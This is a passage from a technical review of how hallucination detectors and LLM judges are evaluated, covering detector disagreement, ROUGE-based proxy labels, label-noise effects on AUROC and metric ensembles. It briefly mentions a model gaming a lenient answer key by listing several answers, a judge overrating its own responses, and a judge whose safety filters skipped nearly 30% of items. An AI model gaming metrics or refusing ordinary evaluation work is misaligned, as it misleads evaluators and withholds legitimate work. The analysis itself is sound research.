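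Better detectors also disagree. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five detectors that judge whether a document supports a claim, using 14 human-labelled datasets, four of which came from splitting a single dataset. The two best detectors were GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a much smaller open model, with average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4% respectively. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of supported claims a detector accepts and the share of unsupported claims it flags.

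Godbole and Jia measured the overlap between two detectors' flags by dividing the number of claims both flagged by the number at least one flagged. If each detector flags 100 claims and 60 of them are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. For the two best detectors, the overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. Two developers studying the same system's errors, each using a different one of these detectors, would therefore read substantially different lists of claims.

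Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which type of mistake a detector makes more often. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and flagged 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse. The two have the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo misses more hallucinations and Bespoke-MiniCheck raises more false alarms.

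These differences carry over to estimates of how often a system hallucinates. On one set of dialogue summaries, all five detectors had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the rate of remaining errors by 12.3 percentage points, while a small MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2. For whole summaries, which fail if any claim in them fails, GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was 18.3 points too low and MiniCheck's was 21.2 points too high.

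Tuning a threshold on human-labelled claims from one system can reduce this error for other systems, but only if the threshold is chosen to make the estimated rate accurate. On answers generated from Yelp data, Godbole and Jia cut Bespoke-MiniCheck's average error from 15.4 points to 6.0 this way. When they chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy instead, the error rose to 19.3.

### The factor-analysis ensemble

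Kulkarni and colleagues built their ensemble from five detectors: UniEval consistency, K-BERTScore, Q², Critic and the LLM judge. The first three give continuous scores and the last two give yes-or-no verdicts, so a plain average would mix different scales. They used factor analysis of mixed data (FAMD), which handles both. FAMD looks for a factor F, one number per answer, that maximises

Σ r²(F, x) + Σ η²(F, z)

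Here r² is the squared correlation between F and a continuous score x, and η² is the share of the variation in F that a verdict z accounts for. Each detector can add at most 1 to the total, so no detector dominates just because of its scale.

This calculation is appealing because it needs no ground truth, but the factor reflects whatever the detectors have most in common. If three of the five scores mostly rise with the length of the answer and the other two track its truth, the main factor will probably track length. The direction of a factor is also arbitrary, so someone still has to decide which end means "hallucinated".

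The ensemble's PR-AUC ranged from 0.96 on the Wizard set to 0.42 on HaluEval dialogue. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report the weights, so the cause of the low dialogue score is uncertain, but three of the five members were near or below chance on that set. The ensemble's weighted F1 there was 0.45, against 0.74 for the judge alone. On the HaluEval questions, the ensemble matched Q² at 0.87. It beat its best member only on the Wizard set, by two points.

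That is a modest result, although someone without labels would not have known which member to pick. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the ensemble does well when the yes-or-no detectors and the continuous ones differ widely in performance, because they may then capture complementary aspects of hallucination. The evidence for this comes from two of the five datasets and compares F1 with PR-AUC.

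### Why no detector wins

The detectors give different results partly because they measure different things. K-BERTScore measures how close a reply is in meaning to the source passage. The LLM judge is instructed to count a reply as hallucinated if it adds anything to the passage, even when the addition fits the conversation. A reply with one true extra detail can therefore score well on K-BERTScore and still be labeled hallucinated by the judge.

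Godbole and Jia found that the overlap in wording between a claim and the document strongly affected all their detectors. In summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the document's phrasing, and they often rejected supported claims that paraphrased it. Some detectors also have to read a long document in pieces, so they may flag a supported claim that combines facts from distant passages, because no single piece supports it.

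Even closely related detectors can respond to different faults. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, studied three statistics of a model's internal states. At each layer, the model represents each of the m tokens in a text as a vector. Multiplying every pair of vectors together gives a matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_m, and two of the statistics come from these:

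hidden score = (1/m) × Σ log λ_i

matrix entropy = −Σ q_i log q_i, where q_i = λ_i / Σ λ_j

The hidden score measures the volume the vectors span, and matrix entropy measures how evenly they spread across directions. The third statistic, the attention score, is the average logarithm of each token's weight on itself when the model combines information from different tokens.

Yeats and colleagues wrote questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events and how many times a word appears in a list. They generated the answers from a template, so they knew which were right, and then added several kinds of faults. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, were as follows.

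| Fault and subject | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, all subjects | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Contradictory answers, all subjects | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short, all subjects | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

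The statistic that best detects wrong numbers differs between mathematics and history. When the subjects are pooled, all three statistics fall to 0.60 or less, because scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. If correct history answers tend to score higher than wrong multiplication answers, a single ranking cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. All the figures are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the layer that gave the best result.

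To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues compared each answer's score with the scores of the same answer after changing its number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. For small errors, this raised the hidden score's pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. The method depends on knowing which part of the answer to change and how, which is easy for a number but much harder for a paragraph.

For contradictory answers, an AUROC of 0.03 means that the hidden score almost always ranked a contradictory answer as safer than a correct one. This matters when combining detectors because matrix entropy separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly, and averaging it with the hidden score would counteract that signal.

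Performance also depends on the task and on the model that wrote the answers. *OpenHalDet* ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four main models, with labels from GPT-4o-mini rather than people. One detector, EigenScore, measures how much a model's internal states vary across repeated answers. It was the best of the 16 on code written by Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.72. It scored 0.51 on the same model's answers to science questions and 0.54 on code written by Qwen3 14B.

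On answers from Llama 3.2 3B, detectors with more access to the model's workings scored about the same on average as those with less. Detectors that use only text averaged 0.661, those that also use token probabilities averaged 0.665, and those that use internal states averaged 0.659. The internal-state detectors included both MIND, at 0.75, and CCS, at 0.57. MIND had an advantage because *OpenHalDet* trained it on labelled examples from each dataset. Those labels also came from GPT-4o-mini, so MIND may have learned some of that model's labelling mistakes.

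Semantic entropy had an average AUROC between 0.58 and 0.62 in this comparison, far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. *OpenHalDet* used five samples per question instead of ten, a different entailment model and different tasks, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one cause. A published AUROC is at best a rough guide to how a detector will perform in a new setting.

On small models, a detector can give correct answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the six detectors, including an LLM judge, did this. The best detector, which asked the model to evaluate its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.69.

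Refusals cause disagreement too. Kulkarni and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. The models got low K-BERTScores, presumably because a refusal has little in common with the expected text, but good results from Critic and the LLM judge. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), an LLM judge classified an answer containing "I don't know" as a refusal, while the human annotators marked it as incorrect. The classifier in *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) did not classify "the provided excerpt does not contain" as a refusal. *OpenHalDet* leaves refusals out of its scores. The way refusals are scored can therefore make a cautious model look very good or very bad.

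### Newer LLM judges

Newer judges agree with human labels much more often. The gpt-4o-mini judge matched between 66% and 83% of the labels in Kulkarni and colleagues' five sets, which, given how often it flagged answers, works out to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.55. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 99% of the samples, and three judges from different companies agreed with one another on 97.7%. These tasks were different and probably easier, so not all of the improvement comes from better judges.

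*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) had three graduate annotators check GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts on responses from four leading models. The judge and the annotators agreed 90% to 93% of the time, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.88, and ranked the four models in the same order. GPT-5.6 Sol rated every model 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points too highly. It overrated its own responses the most, though a difference this small could be chance.

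Some of the remaining disagreement is about how strictly to judge a claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. On larger samples, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator 90.2% of the time and with the other 95.0%, while GPT-5.2 agreed with them 82.4% and 94.1% of the time. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement. A model judge can therefore agree with a person about as often as two people agree with each other.

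Not every new judge is reliable. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) concludes from the literature that no single factuality metric has yet proved robust, general and cheap enough across tasks. Judges can also be impractical. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, running Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 items cost about $150, and Gemini's safety filters made it skip nearly 30% of them.

The choice of judge can also change a study's conclusion. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to turn structured facts into sentences. They altered some of the facts to test whether models are less faithful to information that contradicts what they have learned. The researchers rated 540 outputs by hand on a scale from 1 to 5 and used the ratings to tune the judge's instructions, then rated another 108 to check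 the result. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning outputs | Kappa, 108 new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Kochelka and colleagues had tuned the instructions with DeepSeek, and its fall on the new outputs suggests that they had fitted the instructions too closely to the first sample. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people but cost too much to run on the full dataset, so they used Kimi K3. Altering the facts lowered faithfulness by 0.05 points in Kimi's scores and by 0.18 in DeepSeek's scores for the same sentences.

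On the hand-rated outputs, Kimi's scores were higher than the human ones by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were altered. This 0.19-point difference is nearly four times the effect measured with Kimi's scores, so Kochelka and colleagues could not cleanly separate the models' behaviour from Kimi's bias.

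## When the answer key is itself a proxy: ROUGE and LLM judges

Many published AUROCs for hallucination detectors come from tests in which nobody read the answers. Researchers have a model answer questions that come with short reference answers, then use an automatic rule to label which of the model's answers are hallucinated. These labels are called proxy labels because they stand in for ground truth. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists the answer keys used in 14 papers on such detectors. Five papers used ROUGE, five used an LLM judge, and only two used human labels.

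### The 0.3 rule

ROUGE-L, the usual version of ROUGE in these tests, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that sequence has L words, the answer has n and the reference has m, then precision is L/n, recall is L/m, and their harmonic mean is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + m)

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. *Semantic Density* (2024) used the same cut-off, and other detector papers used 0.5. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) also labelled answers by a ROUGE-L threshold.

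*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer that fails. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813", and a model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reply has 12 words and shares one with the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule labels it hallucinated. No answer of six or more words can pass against a one-word reference, because its score is at most 2/7, or 0.29. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most reference answers in the datasets they examined are one or two words long.

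The rule can also accept a wrong answer. In another of Janiak and colleagues' examples, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model's answer is "23 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the score is 0.5.

Kuhn and colleagues checked that their results held under exact matching and under ROUGE-1, which counts shared words in any order. *Semantic Density* varied the ROUGE-L cut-off from 0.1 to 1.0, and its method still outperformed the others. Neither check could rule out a bias against long answers, since all three scoring rules penalise extra words.

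A better cut-off does not solve the problem either. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 human-labelled answers, and the cut-offs that best matched the labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on which model wrote the answers. Even with these cut-offs, Cohen's kappa with the human labels was only 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.81 between two human annotators on a subset.

### ROUGE and a judge against human labels

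Janiak and colleagues took 200 answers that Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. Three annotators marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals were then counted as incorrect. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.799. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was given the question, the reference answer and Mistral's answer.

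| Answer key | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |

These figures are consistent with a sample in which people marked 70 of the 200 answers as hallucinated. ROUGE would then have labelled 167 answers as hallucinated, 100 of them wrongly, and the judge would have labelled 91, 24 of them wrongly. Each would have missed three real hallucinations. On those counts, the agreement column is Cohen's kappa, and the labels match the human ones for 48.5% of answers with ROUGE and 86.5% with the judge.

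The paper's discussion of this table says that ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations. The table shows the opposite, and the abstract also describes high recall and very low precision.

The table also doesn't show how often either key is wrong in general, because Janiak and colleagues chose the sample to include cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The full set of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open gives a better idea of the scale. ROUGE marked 7.8% of them correct and the judge marked 39.0% correct, so at least 31% of all the answers were rejected by ROUGE but accepted by the judge.

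Much of this gap comes from the format of the answers. The prompt asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", but the models often ignored that. When Janiak and colleagues added five sample questions with very short answers to the prompt, Mistral's accuracy was 20.9% by ROUGE and 35.8% by the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two scores nearly matched, at 28.1% and 29.2%.

### Detector scores under the new key

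Janiak and colleagues then used each answer key to score the same detectors on the same answers. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no sample questions.

| Detector | ROUGE key | Judge key |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
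| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Perplexity ranks answers by the average negative log-probability of their tokens. Effective rank, much like matrix entropy, measures how widely a model's internal states spread across directions. Length-normalised entropy measures the spread over repeated samples after adjusting their probabilities for length.

Perplexity fell from 0.852, a good score, to 0.584, which is only slightly better than chance. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but it divides the difference by the new score. Relative to the old score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy moved from fifth place in this table to first.

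The paper's conclusion describes steep drops across all methods, but that fits Mistral's results better than Llama's. Llama's average scores over three datasets rose slightly under the judge's answer key, from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy and from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity. The study's results also call for some caution. None of its AUROCs is below 0.5, even for detectors close to chance, which suggests that the direction of each detector's score may have been fitted to the labels. The study also counts refusals as hallucinations, although detecting an "I don't know" is a different task from detecting a false claim. In one setting, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions.

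### Answer length as a detector

The best detector under the ROUGE key, at 0.934, measured only the answer's length. This is unsurprising because the key itself rejects long answers. Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently had ROUGE scores below 0.3, whether or not they were true.

When an LLM judge marked the answers, length still scored 0.634, ahead of perplexity. Wrong answers did tend to be longer, perhaps because a model that starts with an error adds more false detail to support it. With sample questions in the prompt, the average length of ten repeated answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama, the variation in length across the ten answers scored 0.751, slightly above EigenScore at 0.747 but below semantic entropy at 0.773.

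Length is therefore a useful baseline. A complicated detector that can't beat it on the same answers may be measuring little besides length. EigenScore, for example, correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

To isolate the effect of length, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. On NQ-Open, the AUROC under the ROUGE key rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.964 with four repetitions. (Based on the starting figure, the detector appears to have been perplexity.) The repetition didn't change what the answers claimed, so the improvement can't reflect better detection of false claims.

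### Random errors and errors that follow length

Every proxy key contains some wrong labels, and whether they matter for a comparison depends on where they fall. Let a be the share of wrong labels among the answers labelled hallucinated, and b the share among those labelled correct. If the errors are random, meaning that they have nothing to do with the detector's score once the true label is fixed, then

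measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

This formula rearranges a result from *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015). AUROC compares pairs of answers, one from each labelled class, so the formula follows from considering which labels in a pair are wrong. For example, the true AUROC might be 0.80, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1.

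- Both labels are right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs, and the detector ranks 80% of these correctly.
- Both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of pairs. The key has the pair backwards, so the detector appears to be right only 20% of the time.
- In the other 26%, one label is wrong, so both answers are really of the same kind and the detector appears to be right half the time.

The total is 0.576 + 0.004 + 0.130 = 0.71, and the formula gives the same result: 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3. A weaker detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a measured AUROC of 0.64. Random errors shrink both scores towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher as long as a + b is below 1. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, so detecting it reliably takes roughly twice as many answers.

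Random errors can't explain perplexity's high AUROC of 0.852 under the ROUGE key. That key labelled 92.2% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers hallucinated, while the judge's key labelled 61.0%. If the judge is right, at least 34% of the answers that ROUGE labelled hallucinated were correct (a ≥ 0.34). Random errors at that rate would lower a true AUROC of 0.584 to 0.56 or less.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that a detector's score can be inflated when the answer key's errors depend on something the detector also tracks, such as answer length. One common detector multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of risk. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.73 for three tokens and 0.28 for twelve. The detector therefore flags a long, correct answer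 as risky, and ROUGE labels it hallucinated. Both are wrong, but the test counts their agreement as a success for the detector. A detector that ignores length doesn't get this undeserved credit, so the worse detector can score higher.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight detectors under seven answer keys, using four models and four datasets. The detectors' ranking changed with the key. Simple length baselines were competitive under keys based on shared words or numerical representations of meaning, but came last under the two that used a language model as the judge.

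Researchers can also make a method look better, deliberately or not, through their choice of answer key. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable key for each detector and counted how often it finished in the top three. Compared with using an average of several judges as the key, this raised perplexity's top-three finishes from 12.5% to 44.4% of cases, and answer length's from 31.2% to 56.2%.

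Using only ROUGE-L's recall removes the penalty for length. If the key requires every word of the reference to appear in order, the *Pride and Prejudice* answer passes. But "1811, 1812 or 1813" also passes, and Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by listing several answers. Recall also agreed less well with human judgments than the LLM judges did.

### An LLM judge as the new key

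An LLM judge usually provides a much better answer key than ROUGE. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. The human labels contradicted 83 of the judge's 952 "incorrect" labels and 4 of its 901 "correct" labels, so *a* is about 0.09 and *b* about 0.004. If the errors were random, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.77. In *HALP* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers. This figure may be so much higher than in Janiak and colleagues' study partly because *HALP*'s sample was stratified rather than chosen for disagreements.

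A judge's high accuracy is less reassuring when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers are hallucinated, and a judge labels 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 95 of the hallucinated answers and 95 of the 1,900 correct ones. Half of its "hallucinated" labels are wrong, so a is 0.5, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 will appear to have an AUROC of about 0.65.

The judge's instructions matter at least as much as the choice of model. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges two main kinds of prompt, a strict one based on the faithfulness criterion and a looser one based on the factual criterion. People considered 147 of 300 answers by Mistral 7B free of hallucination. With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of those 147 as hallucinated, for a kappa of 0.021. With the looser prompt, it mislabelled 40 of them and missed 17 real hallucinations, for a kappa of 0.619.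 Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, with kappas of 0.693 and 0.706.

A strict judge can reintroduce ROUGE's length bias, since longer answers have more room for details that the reference leaves out. When Valjakka and colleagues cut the extra material from answers, the share of correct answers that the strict prompt mislabelled fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Other judges may have a milder version of this problem. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a judge's errors correlated weakly with text length (0.17), which could still affect a comparison between two detectors with similar scores if only one of them tracks length.

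Vocabulary and writing style, like length, could link a judge's errors to a detector's, but would be harder to notice. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same language model as both judge and detector.

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing a detector's AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the measured score could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between detectors. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten helped little further. Averaging reduces the effect of individual judges' quirks but doesn't remove errors the judges share.

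Reporting results under several answer keys can also help if the keys have different weaknesses. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses an LLM judge, ROUGE-L and a measure of shared tokens. The last two both penalise extra words, so together they are closer to one additional check than two. Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can verify the answer exactly, as when unit tests check code, but most factual questions can't be checked this way.

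For those, the judge needs its own test on human-labelled answers, as Valjakka and colleagues and Santilli and colleagues both recommend. The annotators must apply the criterion that the test is meant to measure. Santilli and colleagues' annotators, for example, judged only whether an answer matched the reference and were told to ignore their own knowledge, so their labels can't reveal a mistake in the reference. The sample should also be random, or weighted to match the full set, because a sample of disagreements gives misleading values for a and b. Comparing the judge's error rates on short and long answers shows whether its mistakes depend on length. If they do, a detector's lead under that judge may come from errors in the answer key.

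## Averaging metrics with equal weights: the WikiBio experiment

Someone without a reliable answer key may still be able to run several detectors and average their scores. Forbes, Katlana and Ortiz (2023), in *Metric Ensembles for Hallucination Detection*, argued that this approach suits the field well because there are many different detectors, none is clearly the best, and getting the truth is "prohibitively slow and expensive". They tested it on the WikiBio dataset, 238 GPT-3 biographies that Manakul and colleagues had labelled. The average agreed with human ratings better than most of the individual detectors did, but less well than GPT-4 alone.

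### Equal weights in psychology

Long before language models, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a plain average can compete with carefully fitted weights. One of his examples used an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college to predict how professors would rate 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. Regression, which fits the weights to known outcomes, had a correlation of 0.38 with the professors' ratings when tested on students outside the fitting sample. Equal weights had a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of only 0.19, although Dawes had committee ratings for just 23 students.

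Equal weights don't always outperform regression. In a study that used 11 personality test scores to predict the diagnoses of 861 psychiatric patients, regression reached 0.46 and equal weights 0.34. The large sample probably explains much of the difference. Dawes estimated that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor to outperform equal weights, and this study had 78.

Equal weights usually lose little because different weightings of the same scores tend to rank cases in a similar order. Even if two scores X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

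Dawes also recommended equal weights for cases where nobody can measure the outcome. A psychology department might want to admit the students who will have the most fulfilling careers, but it would have to wait at least 20 years to identify them. It can still average the students' exam scores, grades and references, because it has good reason to think each rises with career fulfillment. Someone with several hallucination detectors and no true labels is in much the same position.

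The method requires the scores to be on a common scale, which usually means subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It also requires knowing whether a high value of each score is good or bad. This is less obvious for hallucination detectors than for exam grades. For example, the hidden score that Yeats and colleagues tested almost always ranked contradictory answers as safer than correct ones.

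A formula in one of Dawes's footnotes gives the correlation between the truth and an average of M standardised scores:

correlation of the average = (c₁ + … + c_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)s)

Here c₁ to c_M are the individual scores' correlations with the truth, and s is the mean correlation between pairs of scores. If all the c's are positive, the average does at least as well as the typical score, though it may do worse than the best one.

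### How averaging reduces error

Forbes and colleagues took their mathematical argument from the physicists Michael Perrone and Leon Cooper, who worked on combining neural networks. Perrone and Cooper (1992), in *When Networks Disagree*, define a network's error as the difference between the true value and the network's estimate. For detectors, call the errors m₁ to m_N. The error of the average score is then the average of the errors, and its square is

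(1/N²) × (Σ m_i² + Σ m_i m_j)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different detectors, with each pair counted twice. If the errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the products m_i m_j also average zero, because positive and negative ones cancel. Only the first sum is left, so the mean squared error of the average is 1/N of the members' mean squared error. Four such detectors would cut it to a quarter.

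Real detectors share some of their mistakes. Suppose that every detector has the same error variance v and that any two have an error correlation of r. The first sum then contributes Nv and the second contributes N(N − 1)rv, so the error variance of the average is

v(r + (1 − r)/N)

The table shows the share of the original error variance that remains after averaging.

| Error correlation r | 2 detectors | 7 detectors | Unlimited detectors |
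|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 83% | 80% |

If the detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them can remove at most a fifth of the error variance, however many detectors there are. Perrone and Cooper saw a similar limit when they averaged networks that recognised handwritten characters. Performance improved strikingly with the second network and stopped improving after six or eight.

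Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the detectors share. If each one underestimates an answer's risk by 0.1, so does their average. A constant shift like this doesn't affect AUROC or correlation with human ratings, because the order and spacing of the scores stay the same. But it does matter when setting a threshold or estimating how often a system hallucinates.

The corresponding equation in Forbes and colleagues' paper is wrong. It gives the error of the average as the mean error divided by N, but the error of the average equals the mean error. Suppose the true score is 0.5 and two detectors give 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.7, which is off by 0.2, and the mean of their errors is also 0.2. The equation would give 0.1. Under Perrone and Cooper's assumptions, the mean *squared* error falls by a factor of N, so the typical size of an error falls by √N. Nine detectors would cut it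 to a third, rather than to the ninth that the equation implies.

### Diverse errors of similar size

Forbes and colleagues say the detectors in a good ensemble should have errors that are relatively uncorrelated and similar in size. The table above shows why the first condition matters. The second matters because a plain average gives a bad detector as much weight as a good one.

If two detectors have uncorrelated errors with variances a and b, where a is the smaller, their average has error variance (a + b)/4. This is lower than a only if b is less than 3a. If the variances are 1 and 4, for example, the average has error variance 1.25, so the first detector alone is better.

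That doesn't make the second detector useless. Perrone and Cooper showed that if errors are uncorrelated and average zero, the best weights are proportional to 1 divided by each error variance. For variances of 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the error variance of the weighted average is

0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.80

This beats both the better detector alone and the plain average. Detectors therefore need errors of similar size only when they are weighted equally.

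The limit of three times the error variance is lower when the detectors' errors are positively correlated or when there are more than two detectors. If two detectors have an error correlation of 0.5, their plain average beats the better detector only when the worse one has less than about 1.7 times the better one's error variance. Perrone and Cooper's rule for adding a new member implies that if ten equally good detectors have uncorrelated errors, an eleventh improves their average only if its error variance is less than 2.1 times that of each of the ten.

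### The biographies and the metrics

Manakul and colleagues produced the biographies by asking GPT-3 for a Wikipedia passage about a named person. They labelled 27.0% of the sentences as accurate, 33.1% as having minor inaccuracies and 39.9% as having major ones. Forbes and colleagues scored these labels 1, 0.5 and 0, and used each biography's mean score as its human rating. They compared every biography with the real Wikipedia text using 13 metrics from seven families.

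| Family | Method | Weight of each metric | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactSumm | Extracts facts from both texts and counts matches | 1 | 0.50 |
| QAGS | Checks whether both texts answer questions the same way | 1 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE (three versions) | Counts shared words and word sequences | 1/3 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| SMART (three versions) | Matches similar sentences | 1/3 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
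| SummaC (two versions) | Tests entailment between pairs of sentences | 1/2 | 0.50 and 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT (word-rarity version) | Compares the biography with repeated samples | 1 | 0.60 |
| LLM judges (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | Score consistency from 1 to 10 | 1/2 | 0.85 and 0.89 |
| Average of all 13 | | | 0.82 |

The fractional weights give each family the same total weight, so the three versions of ROUGE don't count three times. Forbes and colleagues don't mention standardising the scores when they describe the method, but they must have rescaled them somehow. Otherwise, the judges' marks out of 10 would have dominated the average, since other metrics run from 0 to 1, but the average tracked SMART (0.91) more closely than GPT-4 (0.83).

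The average scored 0.82, compared with 0.75 for QAGS, the best metric that doesn't use an LLM judge. This comparison favors the average, which includes both judges. Without them, the average beat every remaining metric except QAGS, according to a footnote in the paper.

Forbes and colleagues concluded that their second condition had failed, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were so much better than the other metrics that averaging diluted them. That seems right, and Dawes's formula supports it. Based on the published correlations, a standardised average of GPT-4 and ROUGE-1 would reach only about 0.85, below GPT-4 alone. Averaging the two judges would give

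(0.85 + 0.89) / √(2 + 2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.90

which is slightly above GPT-4. (This calculation selects the two best metrics by their agreement with the human ratings, which someone without labels couldn't do.)

The full average looks better if the alternative is to pick a metric blindly. The 13 metrics had a mean correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings, compared with 0.82 for the full average. But few people would pick blindly today, since strong LLM judges have a good record on many tasks, and some evidence favoured them even in 2023.

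Two peculiarities of the dataset limit how far these results apply to other kinds of text. Forbes and colleagues call the biographies summaries, but GPT-3 wrote them from the person's name, without being given the Wikipedia article. A true detail that is missing from the article therefore counts against a biography on most of the metrics, though not in the human ratings. Also, 32 of the 238 biographies are hallucinated throughout, so a metric can get a fairly high correlation by doing little more than recognising these extreme cases.

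The human ratings contain errors as well. Two people labelled 201 of the 1,908 sentences, and one person labelled each of the rest. For the 201 sentences, Cohen's kappa was 0.595 for the three labels and 0.748 for accurate versus inaccurate. When the two annotators disagreed, Manakul and colleagues kept the harsher label.

### GPT-4 at seven temperatures

Since the judges were the strongest metrics, Forbes and colleagues tried an ensemble made only of GPT-4's scores. They ran the same prompt at seven temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, so the same biography can get a different score each time.

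| Temperature | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.892 |
| 0.2 | 0.889 |
| 0.4 | 0.890 |
| 0.6 | 0.893 |
| 0.8 | 0.895 |
| 1.0 | 0.874 |
| 1.2 | 0.869 |
| Average of all seven | 0.901 |

The average beat the best single temperature by 0.006. Forbes and colleagues took this as a sign that both their conditions held, and suggested a new standard in which people query an LLM several times and combine the answers.

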